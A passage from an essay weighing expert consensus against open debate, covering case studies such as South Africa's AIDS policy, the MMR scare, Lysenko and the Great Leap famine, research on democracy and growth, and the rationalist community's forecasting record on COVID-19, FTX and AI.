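| Scientist | Alexander's finding | Fits the story? |
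|---|---|---|
| Svante Arrhenius (charged particles in solutions) | His examiners were unimpressed, but leading chemists competed to work with him | No |
| Hannes Alfvén (physics of electrically charged gases) | Physicists ignored his ideas for about thirty years | Yes |
| John Logie Baird (television) | Witnesses to his demonstration were amazed, not dismissive | No |
| Robert Bakker (warm-blooded dinosaurs) | He learned the idea from his professor | No |
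| John Bardeen and Walter Brattain (the transistor) | The compiler of the list withdrew the claim | No |
| J Harlen Bretz (giant prehistoric floods) | The list is basically right | Yes |
| Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar (collapse of stars) | One eminent astronomer attacked him, but others supported him quietly | Half |
| Ernst Chladni (meteorites) | Scientists scorned the idea for only a few years | Half |
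| Francis Crick and James Watson (DNA) | They faced academic rivalry, not ridicule | No |
| Christian Doppler (the Doppler effect) | Alexander found no sign of ridicule | No |

That makes three out of ten. Alexander estimates that recognition took perhaps ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. He concludes that there are very few cases in which more than 90% of scientists believe something that better-informed people know to be false.

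The check shows that the list is unreliable. The list includes only people who were right and records how badly their colleagues treated them, so it cannot show how often a consensus is wrong or how likely a ridiculed scientist is to be right.

Alexander doubted his own conclusion, partly because he had made it almost impossible to refute. If scientists have already abandoned an error, he can say that science corrected itself. If only a few leading scientists reject a view, he can call this the beginning of a correction, and if none do, he can call the critic a crank. He also judged the consensus by comparing it with his own opinions, so he might have been choosing the experts who agreed with him, or adjusting his opinions to theirs without noticing.

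Scott Alexander had often been wrong about what the expert consensus was. In three of his examples, he would have thought the experts held the opposite view if there had been no formal survey of them, because journalists and textbooks had misreported their opinions. He had noticed a related problem in Slate Star Codex's *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* (2015), where readers argued less about whether the diet writer Gary Taubes was right than about whether Taubes had really disagreed with the experts. Alexander therefore worried that people would use appeals to consensus to silence critics who were right, and he advised scientists to keep pursuing their doubts even when outsiders would do better to trust the majority.

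## Errors of open societies and errors of closed ones

Sometimes an elected government or much of the public rejects an answer that specialists know to be correct. Defenders of open debate have to account for these errors, and critics of open debate have to compare them with the errors of governments that silence dissent.

Democracy lets people publish, protest, sue and organise against those in power, and it gives every citizen an equal vote in choosing rulers or policies. Brennan's proposed epistocracy would restrict only the votes, so evidence that free criticism works is not evidence against epistocracy.

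### AIDS treatment in South Africa

By 1999 nearly all scientists had agreed for over a decade that HIV causes AIDS. Trials had shown that antiretroviral drugs, which stop the virus multiplying, prolong patients' lives and make mothers less likely to infect their babies. That year South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, declared one of these drugs dangerous and refused to provide it. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and put several dissenting scientists on an advisory panel. His government restricted the use of another drug, nevirapine, although its maker had offered it free, and held up a $72 million foreign grant to one province.

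In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) estimated how many lives were lost between 2000 and 2005 because the country treated fewer AIDS patients than it could have. For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients who got the drugs and the share the country could reasonably have treated. In 2004, for example, 320,000 people died, about 10% of patients were on treatment and 40% could have been, so the loss was 96,000 lives. The total for the six years was about 334,000 lives. They also estimated that wider use of the drugs would have prevented 35,000 babies from catching HIV from their mothers.

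The total depends heavily on what share of patients South Africa could have treated. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed 50% by 2005, when Botswana was treating 85% and Namibia 71%. Assuming 40% lowers the total to 227,000, and assuming 70% raises it to 503,000. "Lives lost" should also be read with care, because they assumed treatment would have extended patients' lives by an average of 6.7 years.

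Other estimates are similar. The Western Cape province defied national policy and provided antiretroviral drugs. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* cites the economist Nicoli Nattrass's calculation that South Africa could have prevented 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 by using the drugs at the same rate as the Western Cape. A later model, in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, implies that a swift programme would have prevented about 480,000 more adult deaths by 2014 than the actual one did, though some of that gap came from slow progress after the government changed its policy.

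Campaigners and judges did most to end the government's refusal. The Treatment Action Campaign, a group that included many people with HIV, organised marches, briefed journalists and sued the government. In July 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the state to make nevirapine available in public hospitals. In 2003 the cabinet agreed to a national treatment programme, which began in 2004. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* reports that the programme fell well short of its targets. Mbeki left office in 2008, after his party turned against him for other reasons, and the new health minister completely abandoned the government's earlier position.

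The courts therefore reversed the error after about three years and the cabinet after about four, while the full reversal took about nine. This is good evidence that the freedom to criticise, backed by independent courts, helps to correct errors. Equal votes did less, since the ruling party's share of the vote rose from 66% in 1999 to 70% in 2004, though the approaching 2004 election may have encouraged the cabinet to give way.

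### The vaccine scare

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a report by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues on twelve children with bowel and developmental problems. The parents of eight blamed the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The authors admitted that they had not proved a link, but Wakefield told a press conference that he favoured giving the three vaccines separately. Newspapers and broadcasters covered the story for years.

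Specialists had strong evidence against a link between the MMR vaccine and autism by 2002, when Danish researchers compared the records of more than 500,000 children and found that autism was no more common among the vaccinated. But around that time, a survey by Cardiff University researchers found that about half of the British public thought the evidence was evenly balanced, because the media had given both sides similar coverage. Fewer than a quarter knew that most of the evidence supported the vaccine. The models of propaganda predict this error for a bystander who gives every side equal time.

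In England the share of two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. It began to recover after the journalist Brian Deer reported in 2004 that Wakefield had received money through lawyers preparing to sue the vaccine's makers. Ten of his co-authors then withdrew the paper's interpretation. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, after the doctors' regulator found Wakefield guilty of dishonesty, and vaccination returned to its old level around 2013, fifteen years after the scare began. The effect of Deer's reporting is hard to separate from that of the Danish data or of the public losing interest.

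The free press spread the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and it also exposed Andrew Wakefield, the doctor behind it. Expert institutions were right about the vaccine, but The Lancet, an expert journal, had published his paper and took twelve years to retract it.

The error returned in November 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The agency's scientists had long rejected that view, but the elected president had given control of the health department to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines. Here an elected government made the mistake by overruling specialists, which is the danger critics of democracy warn about.

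### Tobacco

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published large studies showing that people with lung cancer were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. In January 1954 the American cigarette companies replied with an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for independent research into smoking and health. The committee they set up spent much of its money on other possible causes of disease, while the companies' publicists told journalists that scientists still disagreed. The companies only had to keep the argument going, and an executive at Brown & Williamson described doubt as "our product" in a 1969 memo.

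Some of the early doubt that smoking causes lung cancer was reasonable. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that the same genes might make people want to smoke and make them prone to cancer, and comparing patients cannot easily rule that out. But researchers followed tens of thousands of British doctors for years and found that the death rate from lung cancer rose steadily with the number of cigarettes they smoked and fell among those who gave up, a drop that genes could not explain.

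An expert committee under the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee had credibility partly because the tobacco industry had been allowed to strike names from the list of candidates. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed that smoking causes lung cancer rose from about 40% in 1954 to about 70% in 1969. Adult smoking fell much more slowly, from 42% in 1965 to about 12% in the early 2020s. Tobacco companies publicly disputed the link until the late 1990s, by which time lawsuits and leaks had exposed millions of pages of their files. The files showed that the companies' own scientists had largely accepted the link decades earlier.

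Public opinion therefore took about twenty years to catch up with the first strong studies, and the companies took almost fifty. An official panel of experts did more to change people's minds than open debate had done in the previous decade. Freedom to criticise helped later, when lawyers, journalists and whistleblowers got hold of the files. But it had also protected the companies' publicity, and they could pay for much more of it than their critics.

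### Lysenko's biology

The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected the theory of genes. He taught that plants pass on traits they acquire during their lives, and that farmers could therefore breed better crops quickly by changing growing conditions. By the mid-1930s Soviet geneticists had good evidence against him, but he accused his critics of serving the class enemy, and Stalin supported him. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

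In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the Soviet academy of agriculture that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, which ended the discussion. Universities stopped teaching genetics, and by a common estimate about 3,000 biologists were fired or imprisoned.

Biologists abroad kept criticising Lysenko, without effect in the Soviet Union. About 300 Soviet scientists signed a letter of protest in 1955, after Stalin's death, and Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy the following year. But Nikita Khrushchev, the new leader, came to favour him too. A commission could inspect Lysenko's experimental farm only after Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, and it found that Lysenko had misreported his results. He lost his post as head of the Institute of Genetics in 1965, about thirty years after geneticists first showed he was wrong.

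Soviet physics escaped a similar purge. In 1949 officials planned a conference to denounce relativity and quantum mechanics but cancelled it, apparently because the physicists building the atomic bomb relied on both. Officials could blame a poor harvest on the weather or sabotage, but everyone would have noticed if the bomb did not explode. So a dictatorship can preserve sound science when its ruler badly wants a result and can easily tell whether it has been achieved.

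### The Great Leap famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The government merged farms into huge communes, sent millions of farmers to make steel, and told those who stayed to plant seeds very close together, an idea it took from Lysenko. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958 and later admitted that the true figure was about 200 million.

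The false reports were deadly because the state used them to set how much grain it took. Suppose a commune harvests 1,000 tonnes, needs 600 to feed its people and reports 2,000. If the state takes a quarter, an honest report would leave the commune with 750 tonnes. The false one leaves it with 500, and people starve even though the commune grew enough food. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in 2015 that rural death rates during the famine were highest in the regions that produced the most food per person, the opposite of the pattern in normal years. They blamed a procurement system that could not adjust when harvests fell short.

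In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote privately to Mao about the campaign's failures. Mao dismissed him and began purging officials who shared his doubts, which gave those who remained even more reason to exaggerate. The Indian economist Amartya Sen puts the deaths at nearly 30 million, and other estimates run from about 15 million to 45 million. Sen (1999) points out in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that the policies went uncorrected for three years because China had no opposition parties, free press or contested elections.

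Three years is not long compared with the other cases, and South Africa's cabinet took four to change course. But the famine killed between 4% and 5% of China's population on Sen's figure, while the South African refusal killed less than 1% of the population over six years. A closed government can reverse a policy as fast as an open one once its leaders decide to, but nobody can make them decide before the damage is enormous.

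### Sen's claim about famine

Sen's best-known claim is that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. He argues that famines are easy to prevent because they mostly kill poor people who can no longer afford food. Even after a bad harvest, a government can save these people by paying them to work on public projects. Democratic governments are more likely to try, because newspapers and opposition parties tell them that people are going hungry and elections give them a strong reason to act.

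The main evidence comes from India, where famines occurred under British rule up to the Bengal famine of 1943 but stopped after independence in 1947. Sen also cites Botswana and Zimbabwe, which got through severe droughts in the early 1980s without famine.

Critics have suggested several counterexamples to Amartya Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, examines the 1966–67 drought in the Indian state of Bihar and objects that Sen relies partly on assumptions about what motivates politicians. Others point to Niger in 2005, where the elected president denied that there was a famine.

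The most thorough case study, Rubin's *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (2008), describes how floods cut the maize harvest by about 30% in 2001 and how prices then more than quadrupled. Estimates of the deaths start at a few hundred, but Rubin concludes that thousands died. International observers had judged the 1999 election acceptable, and at one point the country had more than twenty newspapers. In Rubin's view, the government knew about the danger but was too weak to respond without foreign aid, and its relations with donors had broken down.

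Malawi's famine does not completely refute Sen. The government owned the only national radio stations, and 43% of people in one survey had never got news from a newspaper. But elections did not punish the government either, since the president's party won again in 2004. Even if Malawi counts as a democracy, its few thousand deaths were far fewer than China's, so the claim that famines are much smaller in democracies still holds.

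A more awkward objection is that Sen can protect his rule by deciding afterwards which countries count as democracies. Crooked Timber's blog post *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) proposed Zimbabwe as a test. Its elections were unfair and its journalists faced harassment, but its newspapers would have reported a famine and, the post argued, President Robert Mugabe could not keep ruling against the people's will. In 2008 Mugabe came second in the first round of a presidential election and kept power through violence, so by the post's own standard Zimbabwe was not a democracy. The example still shows that the rule needs a definition of democracy that people can apply in advance, such as Popper's test of whether voters can remove their rulers without bloodshed.

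Sen's mechanism for preventing famine needs both free criticism and votes. In the Irish famine of the 1840s, newspapers in London and Dublin reported the starvation in detail and members of parliament debated it, but very few of the starving could vote. About a million people died. The famine is one of the better arguments for spreading votes widely, because information alone did not save the starving.

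Sen calls famine the easiest case to analyse. Mass starvation is visible, and voters know whom to blame, but persistent hunger is less newsworthy. In 1989 Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to cause more deaths every eight years than China's famine had. India's free press and elections had done far less to prevent those deaths than to prevent famine.

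### Democracy and economic growth

Economists have looked for a more general effect by comparing economic growth in democracies and other countries. A simple comparison is misleading because the countries differ in many other ways. Countries also tend to become democratic after a few years of falling income, as angry citizens turn on their rulers, so part of the growth that follows may just be recovery.

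Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, tried to deal with both problems. They used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period in which they counted 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. They classed each country each year as a democracy or not, and compared its income per person with what its own past income and worldwide trends would predict. In their model, democracy raises income by a small amount b each year, and a share g of any gain lasts into the next year, so the gains build up to

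long-run effect = b / (1 − g).

With b at about 0.79% and g at about 0.963, this gives 0.79/0.037, or about 21%. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) reproduces the figure from the same data. The margin of error is wide, from about 7% to 35%.

Acemoglu and colleagues checked the result in two other ways. They compared countries that became democratic with others whose recent income had followed a similar path, and found a gain of 20% to 25%. They also used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, as it did in Latin America around 1980. A country that changes because its neighbours did is less likely to be changing because of its own economic prospects. This method gave a gain of about 25% over 25 years.

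Democracies seemed to invest more, educate more children and have less unrest, but Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect on productivity, meaning how much a country produces from given workers and equipment. This is a reason for caution about using the growth result to support open debate, since one might expect productivity to rise too if democracies grew faster because they corrected mistakes more quickly. The growth data fit just as well with a simpler explanation, that elected governments spend more on schools and clinics because voters want them.

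#### Smaller effects and opposite ones

In *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, Eberhardt (2022) reanalysed the same data without assuming that democracy has the same effect everywhere. He estimated the effect separately for each country that became democratic, using countries that never did to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The average gain was about 10%, at most half the original figure. The estimates based on regional waves stopped being statistically significant when he left out between 3% and 7% of the observations, while his own remained significant when he left out much larger shares.

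Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, found the opposite effect for this century. They estimate that being more democratic, by as much as Denmark is than Mexico, lowered a country's growth by two percentage points a year between 2001 and 2019. They tried to isolate democracy's effect using five historical facts, such as how many European settlers died of disease in each colony. Settlers built more representative institutions where they could survive, and those institutions have partly lasted.

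The method works only if the historical facts do not affect recent growth in any other way, which is hard to believe about tropical disease. Narita and Sudo admit that none of the five facts is ideal, but argue that their flaws should bias the results in different directions, and all five gave similar answers. Their result does not directly contradict that of Acemoglu and colleagues, because Narita and Sudo compared different countries during two decades when China and other poor countries were catching up, while Acemoglu and colleagues followed countries before and after their political systems changed. Following the same countries over time is a better way to measure democracy's effect, but those results mostly describe the twentieth century.

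Narita and Sudo also found that democracies recorded more COVID-19 deaths in 2020, about 350 more per million people for the same difference in democracy. They warn that some governments may have misreported their figures. Closed governments can hide deaths more easily, so this comparison probably makes their record look better than it was.

#### Which part of democracy matters

Acemoglu and colleagues say that their measure captures a bundle of institutions, including competitive elections, limits on rulers and some civil rights. Vanessa Boese-Schlosser and Markus Eberhardt tried to study these institutions separately, using data with a score for each one. The ranking of these institutions has changed with each attempt.

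| Study | Parts of democracy that mattered most | Parts that mattered less |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft, countries gaining democracy | Free expression, clean elections, a legislature that checks the government | Freedom of association, courts, rule of law |
| 2024 draft, same question | Free expression, freedom of association, a legislature that checks the government | Clean elections (moderate but steady), courts, rule of law |
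| 2025 paper, countries losing democracy | Free and fair elections | Free expression, courts |

The two drafts are the 2023 and 2024 versions of Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt's *How Does Democracy Cause Growth?*. The third study, their *Democracy in Decline* (2025), found that countries that lost democracy between 1999 and 2023 were about 1.5% poorer on average as a result, and 4% to 6% poorer after two decades.

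Free expression is at the top of both lists of gains, which supports the case for freedom to criticise, but it hardly matters in the study of losses. Countries usually gain or lose free speech, elections and strong parliaments at about the same time, so it is very hard to separate their effects. None of the three studies tests equal votes. The 2024 draft leaves out the right to vote because almost every country now gives it to all adults, so there is too little variation to measure.

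### Central banks

The central bank, which sets interest rates, is the usual example of handing a decision to independent experts. A government that controls the rates may cut them before an election to create jobs. If workers and firms expect this, they raise wages and prices in advance, and the country gets higher inflation without the extra jobs. In theory, officials who do not face elections can avoid this problem.

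In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% inflation. Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent, averaged between 7% and 9%. The countries with independent banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment, so they seemed to have kept inflation low without harming the economy.

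The comparison does not prove that independence was the cause. Germans remembered the ruinous inflation of 1923, and a public that hates inflation may both demand an independent bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. The American economist Adam Posen argued that a strong financial industry, which loses from inflation, could also produce both an independent bank and low inflation. In 2010 Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan studied more than 100 countries, using data from 1980 to 2005 and allowing the effect of independence to vary by country. They found no general link between independence and inflation, and a significant link in only a minority of countries.

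Sudden changes are better evidence, because public attitudes do not change overnight. When a new British government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, investors' expectations of long-run inflation, inferred from bond prices, soon fell by about half a percentage point. Turkey reduced its central bank's independence. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors in under two years and pressed the bank to cut rates while prices were rising, and inflation reached 85% in October 2022. After voters re-elected him in May 2023, he appointed more orthodox officials, who raised rates sharply.

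Independent experts make mistakes too. In 2021 the US Federal Reserve described rising inflation as temporary, although Summers and others had publicly warned of overheating that February. The Fed did not begin raising rates until March 2022, and inflation reached 9% that June.

The evidence moderately supports keeping one technical decision, how to reach an inflation target, away from voters and politicians. It does not support limiting criticism, since critics warned of the Federal Reserve's mistake a year before the bank acted. Nor does it support epistocracy in general. In Britain, elected ministers still choose the inflation target, experts choose how to reach it, and parliament can take that power back. Few other policies have such a widely shared goal or a result that statisticians publish every month.

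### Tests of votes alone

A better test of equal votes would look at places where votes became less equal but freedom of speech stayed the same. American states come close, since they share the federal constitution and a national press. Boese-Schlosser, Desbordes and colleagues (2025) studied states that made voting harder or drew unfair electoral districts between 2000 and 2023. Weakening equal votes did some harm in these states. Inequality and poverty rose, and firms spent less on research and obtained fewer patents, though income per person did not systematically fall.

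Brazil provides a cleaner experiment. Voters there had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and officials discarded a large share of the ballots, mostly from people with little education. In the 1998 election, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got electronic machines, which displayed candidates' photographs. The economist Thomas Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and below that threshold and found that the machines cut wasted votes by more than a tenth of turnout. States where more people gained an effective vote this way later spent more on public health care, and less-educated mothers there had more antenatal visits and fewer underweight babies.

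This was almost the reverse of Brennan's exam, because it added the votes of people most likely to fail it. Their children's health improved, but that is not evidence that they knew more about medicine. Their votes gave politicians a reason to serve them, so the result depended as much on whose interests counted as on who was right.

Both studies concern votes for representatives. The best evidence on policy votes comes from Switzerland, where only some cantons let citizens decide directly on budgets. Lars Feld and Marcel Savioz found in 1997 that output per person was about 5% higher in the cantons with more direct democracy. Rich cantons may have been more willing to trust their citizens with the budget, although Feld and Savioz tested for this and found little sign of it. Swiss voters also receive official booklets that set out the arguments on both sides, and have had more than a century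 of practice.

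## The record of the rationalist community

The rationalist community is the best-known group of people who claim that they can judge hard questions well without credentials because they have learned to reason better than others. It formed in the late 2000s around a blog by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and later around LessWrong, a discussion website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Members try to state their beliefs as probabilities, bet on them and change their minds when the evidence changes. The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible.

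The rationalist community combines open debate with deference to individual judgement. Anyone can post on LessWrong and criticise what others post, but many members defer to a few writers with a reputation for good reasoning. Members have also published dated predictions for more than fifteen years, so outsiders can check some of them.

### The dispute over technocracy

In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) accused the community of an extreme form of technocracy, the view that most policy should be left to experts trained in formal methods. He mainly argued that every formal model leaves something out, and that the gaps tend to match the limited experience of its builders. Technocrats talk to one another in papers and seminars, but take input from the public only as votes, prices or survey answers, so they learn about a failure too late. His examples included the Soviet famine in Ukraine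 in the early 1930s, when Stalin's planners treated early reports of hunger as enemy tricks, and Brasília, a capital that Brazil's architects designed to look impressive from above. He wanted experts to make their systems simple enough for outsiders to criticise, even if that made the systems somewhat less efficient.

Scott Alexander replied in 2021 with Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*. He argued that Weyl had packed five separate questions into one word:

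- Does somebody plan a system, or does it grow by itself?
- Does a fixed rule make the decision, or does human judgement?
- Is the government autocratic or democratic?
- Does expert opinion or popular opinion count for more?
- Do planners consult the people their plans affect?

Failure on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Nobody tested Brasília against a rival design before building it, so its problems are no argument against policies based on experiments. Alexander also listed successful schemes that critics could describe in the same hostile language, such as compulsory vaccination, the court-ordered desegregation of American schools and the interstate highways. He defended fixed rules because they are hard to bend. A formula for drawing compact electoral districts might slightly favour one party, but much less than a map drawn by that party's politicians would.

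In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl admitted that he knew too little about the community's views. But he objected that school desegregation owed a great deal to decades of activism. He also thought Taiwan's success against COVID-19 supported his side, because Audrey Tang, one of the people who led the response, had disliked Silicon Valley's rationalists and set out to work differently.

Neither man counted cases, so their examples cannot show how often expert planning fails. Alexander's distinctions are still useful for interpreting the evidence on forecasting. A prediction market follows a fixed rule but lets anyone take part, so it is technocratic by one of his tests but not by another.

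Weyl later regretted the way he had attacked the community, though not most of his arguments. In *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism* (2021), he wrote that he had confused the rationalists with Silicon Valley as a whole, and had singled them out partly because he was ashamed of having once thought as they did. He called the essay "more a confession and warning than an apology", and said he now disliked most of the community's writing even more.

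### Was the community early on COVID-19?

Members often cite the pandemic as evidence of their good judgement, and their strongest evidence dates from before it began. In 2019 Weyl criticised effective altruists for worrying about "extremely unlikely" disasters, and gave biological catastrophes as one example. By then Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had spent almost $50 million on preparing for pandemics, according to Alexander's reply. But many public health specialists had been warning of pandemics for years. The spending shows that effective altruists took a neglected expert warning seriously, which is a good habit, but not that their methods revealed something the experts had missed.

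The claim that LessWrong noticed the outbreak early is weaker. A critic in the effective altruist movement compared the dates of its posts with what newspapers, investors and governments were doing in early 2020.

| Date in 2020 | On LessWrong | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Late January and early February | A few cautious posts, one recommending vitamins | Masks sell out in some cities, 37% of Americans say they are very concerned, and *The New York Times* reports that experts expect a pandemic |
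| 14–25 February | Worried posts begin to appear | US share prices fall by about 7.5% |
| 25 February | Members discuss when to cancel a workshop, and the top answer relies on official guidance | US health officials warn of severe disruption, and San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | | Canada's health minister advises people to stock up on food and medicine |
| 28 February | The most prominent early post tells readers to prepare | Many people are already stocking up |

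This is good evidence that the website was not ahead of everyone else. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because among so many newspapers, cities and agencies the critic was bound to find some that acted sooner. American health officials were slower on masks. On 29 February the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying them, when many members were already recommending them, and officials did not advise people to cover their faces until April. Members also say they prepared privately in ways that left no trace on the website, such as choosing whom to be locked down with, which may be true but nobody can check now.

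Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser in 2020, has credited the community with convincing him that the government needed a different policy. This is evidence that the community had influence, but weaker evidence that it was early, because he might have learned the same things from other sources. More than 200 scientists were publicly demanding tougher measures by 14 March, nine days before the government announced a lockdown.

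In August 2020 members released microCOVID, a website that estimated the chance of catching the virus from activities such as a meal with friends. It measured risk in units of one in a million, so people could set a limit on their total risk and compare the risk of a haircut with that of a dinner party. It was useful, but other public calculators had appeared by May. Some members kept avoiding fairly safe outdoor activities in 2021, even after vaccination.

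#### Lewis's criticism

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background, was a long-standing member of the effective altruist movement. In April 2020 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, that many effective altruists had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most people. But he thought much of their discussion was overconfident and ignorant.

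He complained, for example, that members were working out for themselves things they could have read in a textbook. Suppose an outbreak has 1,000 known cases, of whom 20 have died, 180 have recovered and 800 are still ill. Dividing deaths by all known cases gives a fatality rate of 2%, which is too low if some of the 800 will die. Dividing deaths by deaths plus recoveries gives 10%, which is too high if people die sooner than they recover. Undetected mild cases push both figures up. Epidemiologists have standard ways to handle these problems.

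Lewis also said that the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of the movement in the considerations they weighed. He said members who criticised the government might turn out to be right, but only "in the way that stopped clocks are right", because they had not dealt with the hard parts of the question. His point about reasoning is fair but hard to test, since a critic can dismiss any correct forecast this way.

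One of Lewis's own examples has held up poorly. He warned that cloth masks might increase infections, citing a trial in which health workers who wore them did worse than a control group. Health authorities soon recommended them. The best later trial, in Bangladesh, found fewer symptomatic infections in villages where researchers promoted surgical masks, but no clear benefit from cloth ones. Lewis was therefore too pessimistic about cloth masks, and some members were too optimistic. He has since said that the community probably did better than the general public, but that it is unclear whether it did better than the authorities, because each side can choose which successes to count.

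In an earlier essay, Lewis wrote that members' agreement with a few leading figures approached "fawning obeisance". This criticism matters more for the theory of crowds, because if a thousand people take their views from five writers, their agreement is worth little more than that of the five.

#### Alexander's scores

Alexander has published a list of predictions with probabilities in most years since 2014 and graded them afterwards, which few commentators do. In April 2020 he made twenty predictions, mostly about the pandemic, and two other LessWrong members, Zvi Mowshowitz and a user called Bucky, answered the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the results.

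His scoring rule amounts to ln(2p), where p is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. An answer of 50% scores zero, and twenty perfect answers score about 14. A 90% forecast gains 0.59 if right and loses 1.61 if wrong, so someone who always says 90% has to be right about 73% of the time to match someone who always says 50%.

Alexander and Bucky scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Mowshowitz scored slightly above zero after a late change to the rules, and he had seen Alexander's answers before giving his own. All three gave at least an 80% chance that the presidential election would have a clear winner within a day, and about a 90% chance that lockdowns would end before November.

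Twenty questions are too few to measure anyone's skill, and several depended on the same events, so a long lockdown could make many answers wrong at once. No epidemiologists answered the same list, so the result does not show that experts would have done better. Still, three people who took forecasting seriously were badly overconfident about the pandemic, and we know this only because one of them published the scores.

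### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's most prominent supporters. As a student he met William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and adopted the idea of earning a fortune to give away. MacAskill advised his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million by September 2022.

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of the wealth of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, consisted of a token that FTX had created. The head of a rival exchange said he would sell his holdings, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Alameda had been using customers' deposits, and about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

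Most of the people who publicly raised concerns about FTX before it failed were outside the movement. When Bankman-Fried described one kind of crypto investment on a Bloomberg podcast in April 2022, his interviewer, the columnist Matt Levine, told him he seemed to be in the Ponzi business. The investor Marc Cohodes, who bets against companies he suspects, also questioned FTX. Nobody is known to have proved the theft before CoinDesk published Alameda's finances.

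Some effective altruists did have relevant information. In 2018 about half of Alameda's staff left, including its co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, after disputes about Bankman-Fried's management and attitude to risk. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that some of them had warned leading effective altruists about him. These warnings predated FTX, which was founded in 2019, but they were a good reason to look harder at a donor on whom many organisations were coming to depend.

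Effective altruists were not unusually gullible about FTX. Large professional investors, including Sequoia Capital and Singapore's state fund Temasek, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in it and had more access to its accounts than any charity did. Forecasters on Metaculus had estimated only about a 1% chance that FTX would default on its customers in 2022.

That forecast was low even on public information alone. Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin found in 2013 that 18 of 40 early bitcoin exchanges had closed. Most of those exchanges were tiny, so the same rate would have been too high for FTX, but a community that recommends starting from the record of similar cases had reason to be more cautious.

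Charities that received FTX's money had little incentive to ask where it came from. The people who distrusted Bankman-Fried mostly shared their doubts in private, and the rest of the movement trusted leaders who vouched for him. As in the experiments on choosing a student president, the movement failed to use facts that only a few of its members knew. It had spent years studying unlikely disasters, but it had not protected itself against losing one of its largest donors.

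### Forecasts about AI

AI is the subject on which the community has made most of its predictions, and on which it disagreed with prevailing opinion for longest.

#### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky has long expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful in a sudden leap. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expected progress to speed up continuously. In November 2021 they looked for a question on which they disagreed and that would be resolved soon. They had trouble finding one, and eventually chose whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard with 35 points out of 42, as AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records.

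In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) had said in advance how much the result should count. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because he had given that outcome a 16% probability to Christiano's 8%, and each doubling is one bit. Otherwise Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

Yudkowsky won the bet, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. His Brier score for the question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. Metaculus forecasters gave it about an 8% chance. A play-money market that opened after Christiano's post traded between 40% and 58% early on, so that small crowd did better than either man. Both men gave a gold medal a higher chance than the superforecasters in the existential risk tournament did a year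 later. Christiano pointed out that he had never worked on automated mathematics, and that the bet was only a weak test of their larger disagreement.

#### Arguing over an old debate

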